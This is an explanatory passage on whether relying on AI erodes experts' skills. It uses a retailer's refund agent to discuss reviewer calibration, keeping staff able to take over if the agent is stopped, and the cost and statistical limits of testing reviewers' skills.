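There is little evidence that relying on AI erodes experts' skills in software teams. Research cited by He and colleagues found that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output remained concentrated among experienced developers. Another paper they cite argues that sustained reliance on AI can erode these skills, but it presents a conceptual framework and does not measure skill over time. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students understood less of the code that an agent had written for them, which shows how a skill gap could start but not that experts lose skills they already have.

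What people read may affect what they learn. A reviewer who sees only unusual or doubtful cases can lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. A random sample gives her some routine cases too. A junior colleague can decide the same cases separately and compare answers with her.

The retailer also needs people who can take over if the owner stops the agent. Deciding 4,000 refunds a month by hand takes 200 hours at three minutes each. If nobody outside the office of the head of refunds remembers how to do it, she may hesitate to stop an agent she knows is faulty.

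The organisation could check whether reviewers' skills are slipping by having each one decide ten past returns a month without seeing the agent's answer. That takes six hours and costs $600 per reviewer each year. The cases need to be about equally difficult from year to year, and someone has to settle the right answers beforehand. Even then, 120 cases a year are only just enough to show that a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% isn't due to chance, so a smaller decline could go unnoticed for several years. Nobody has established how much practice an expert needs to stay good at the work.
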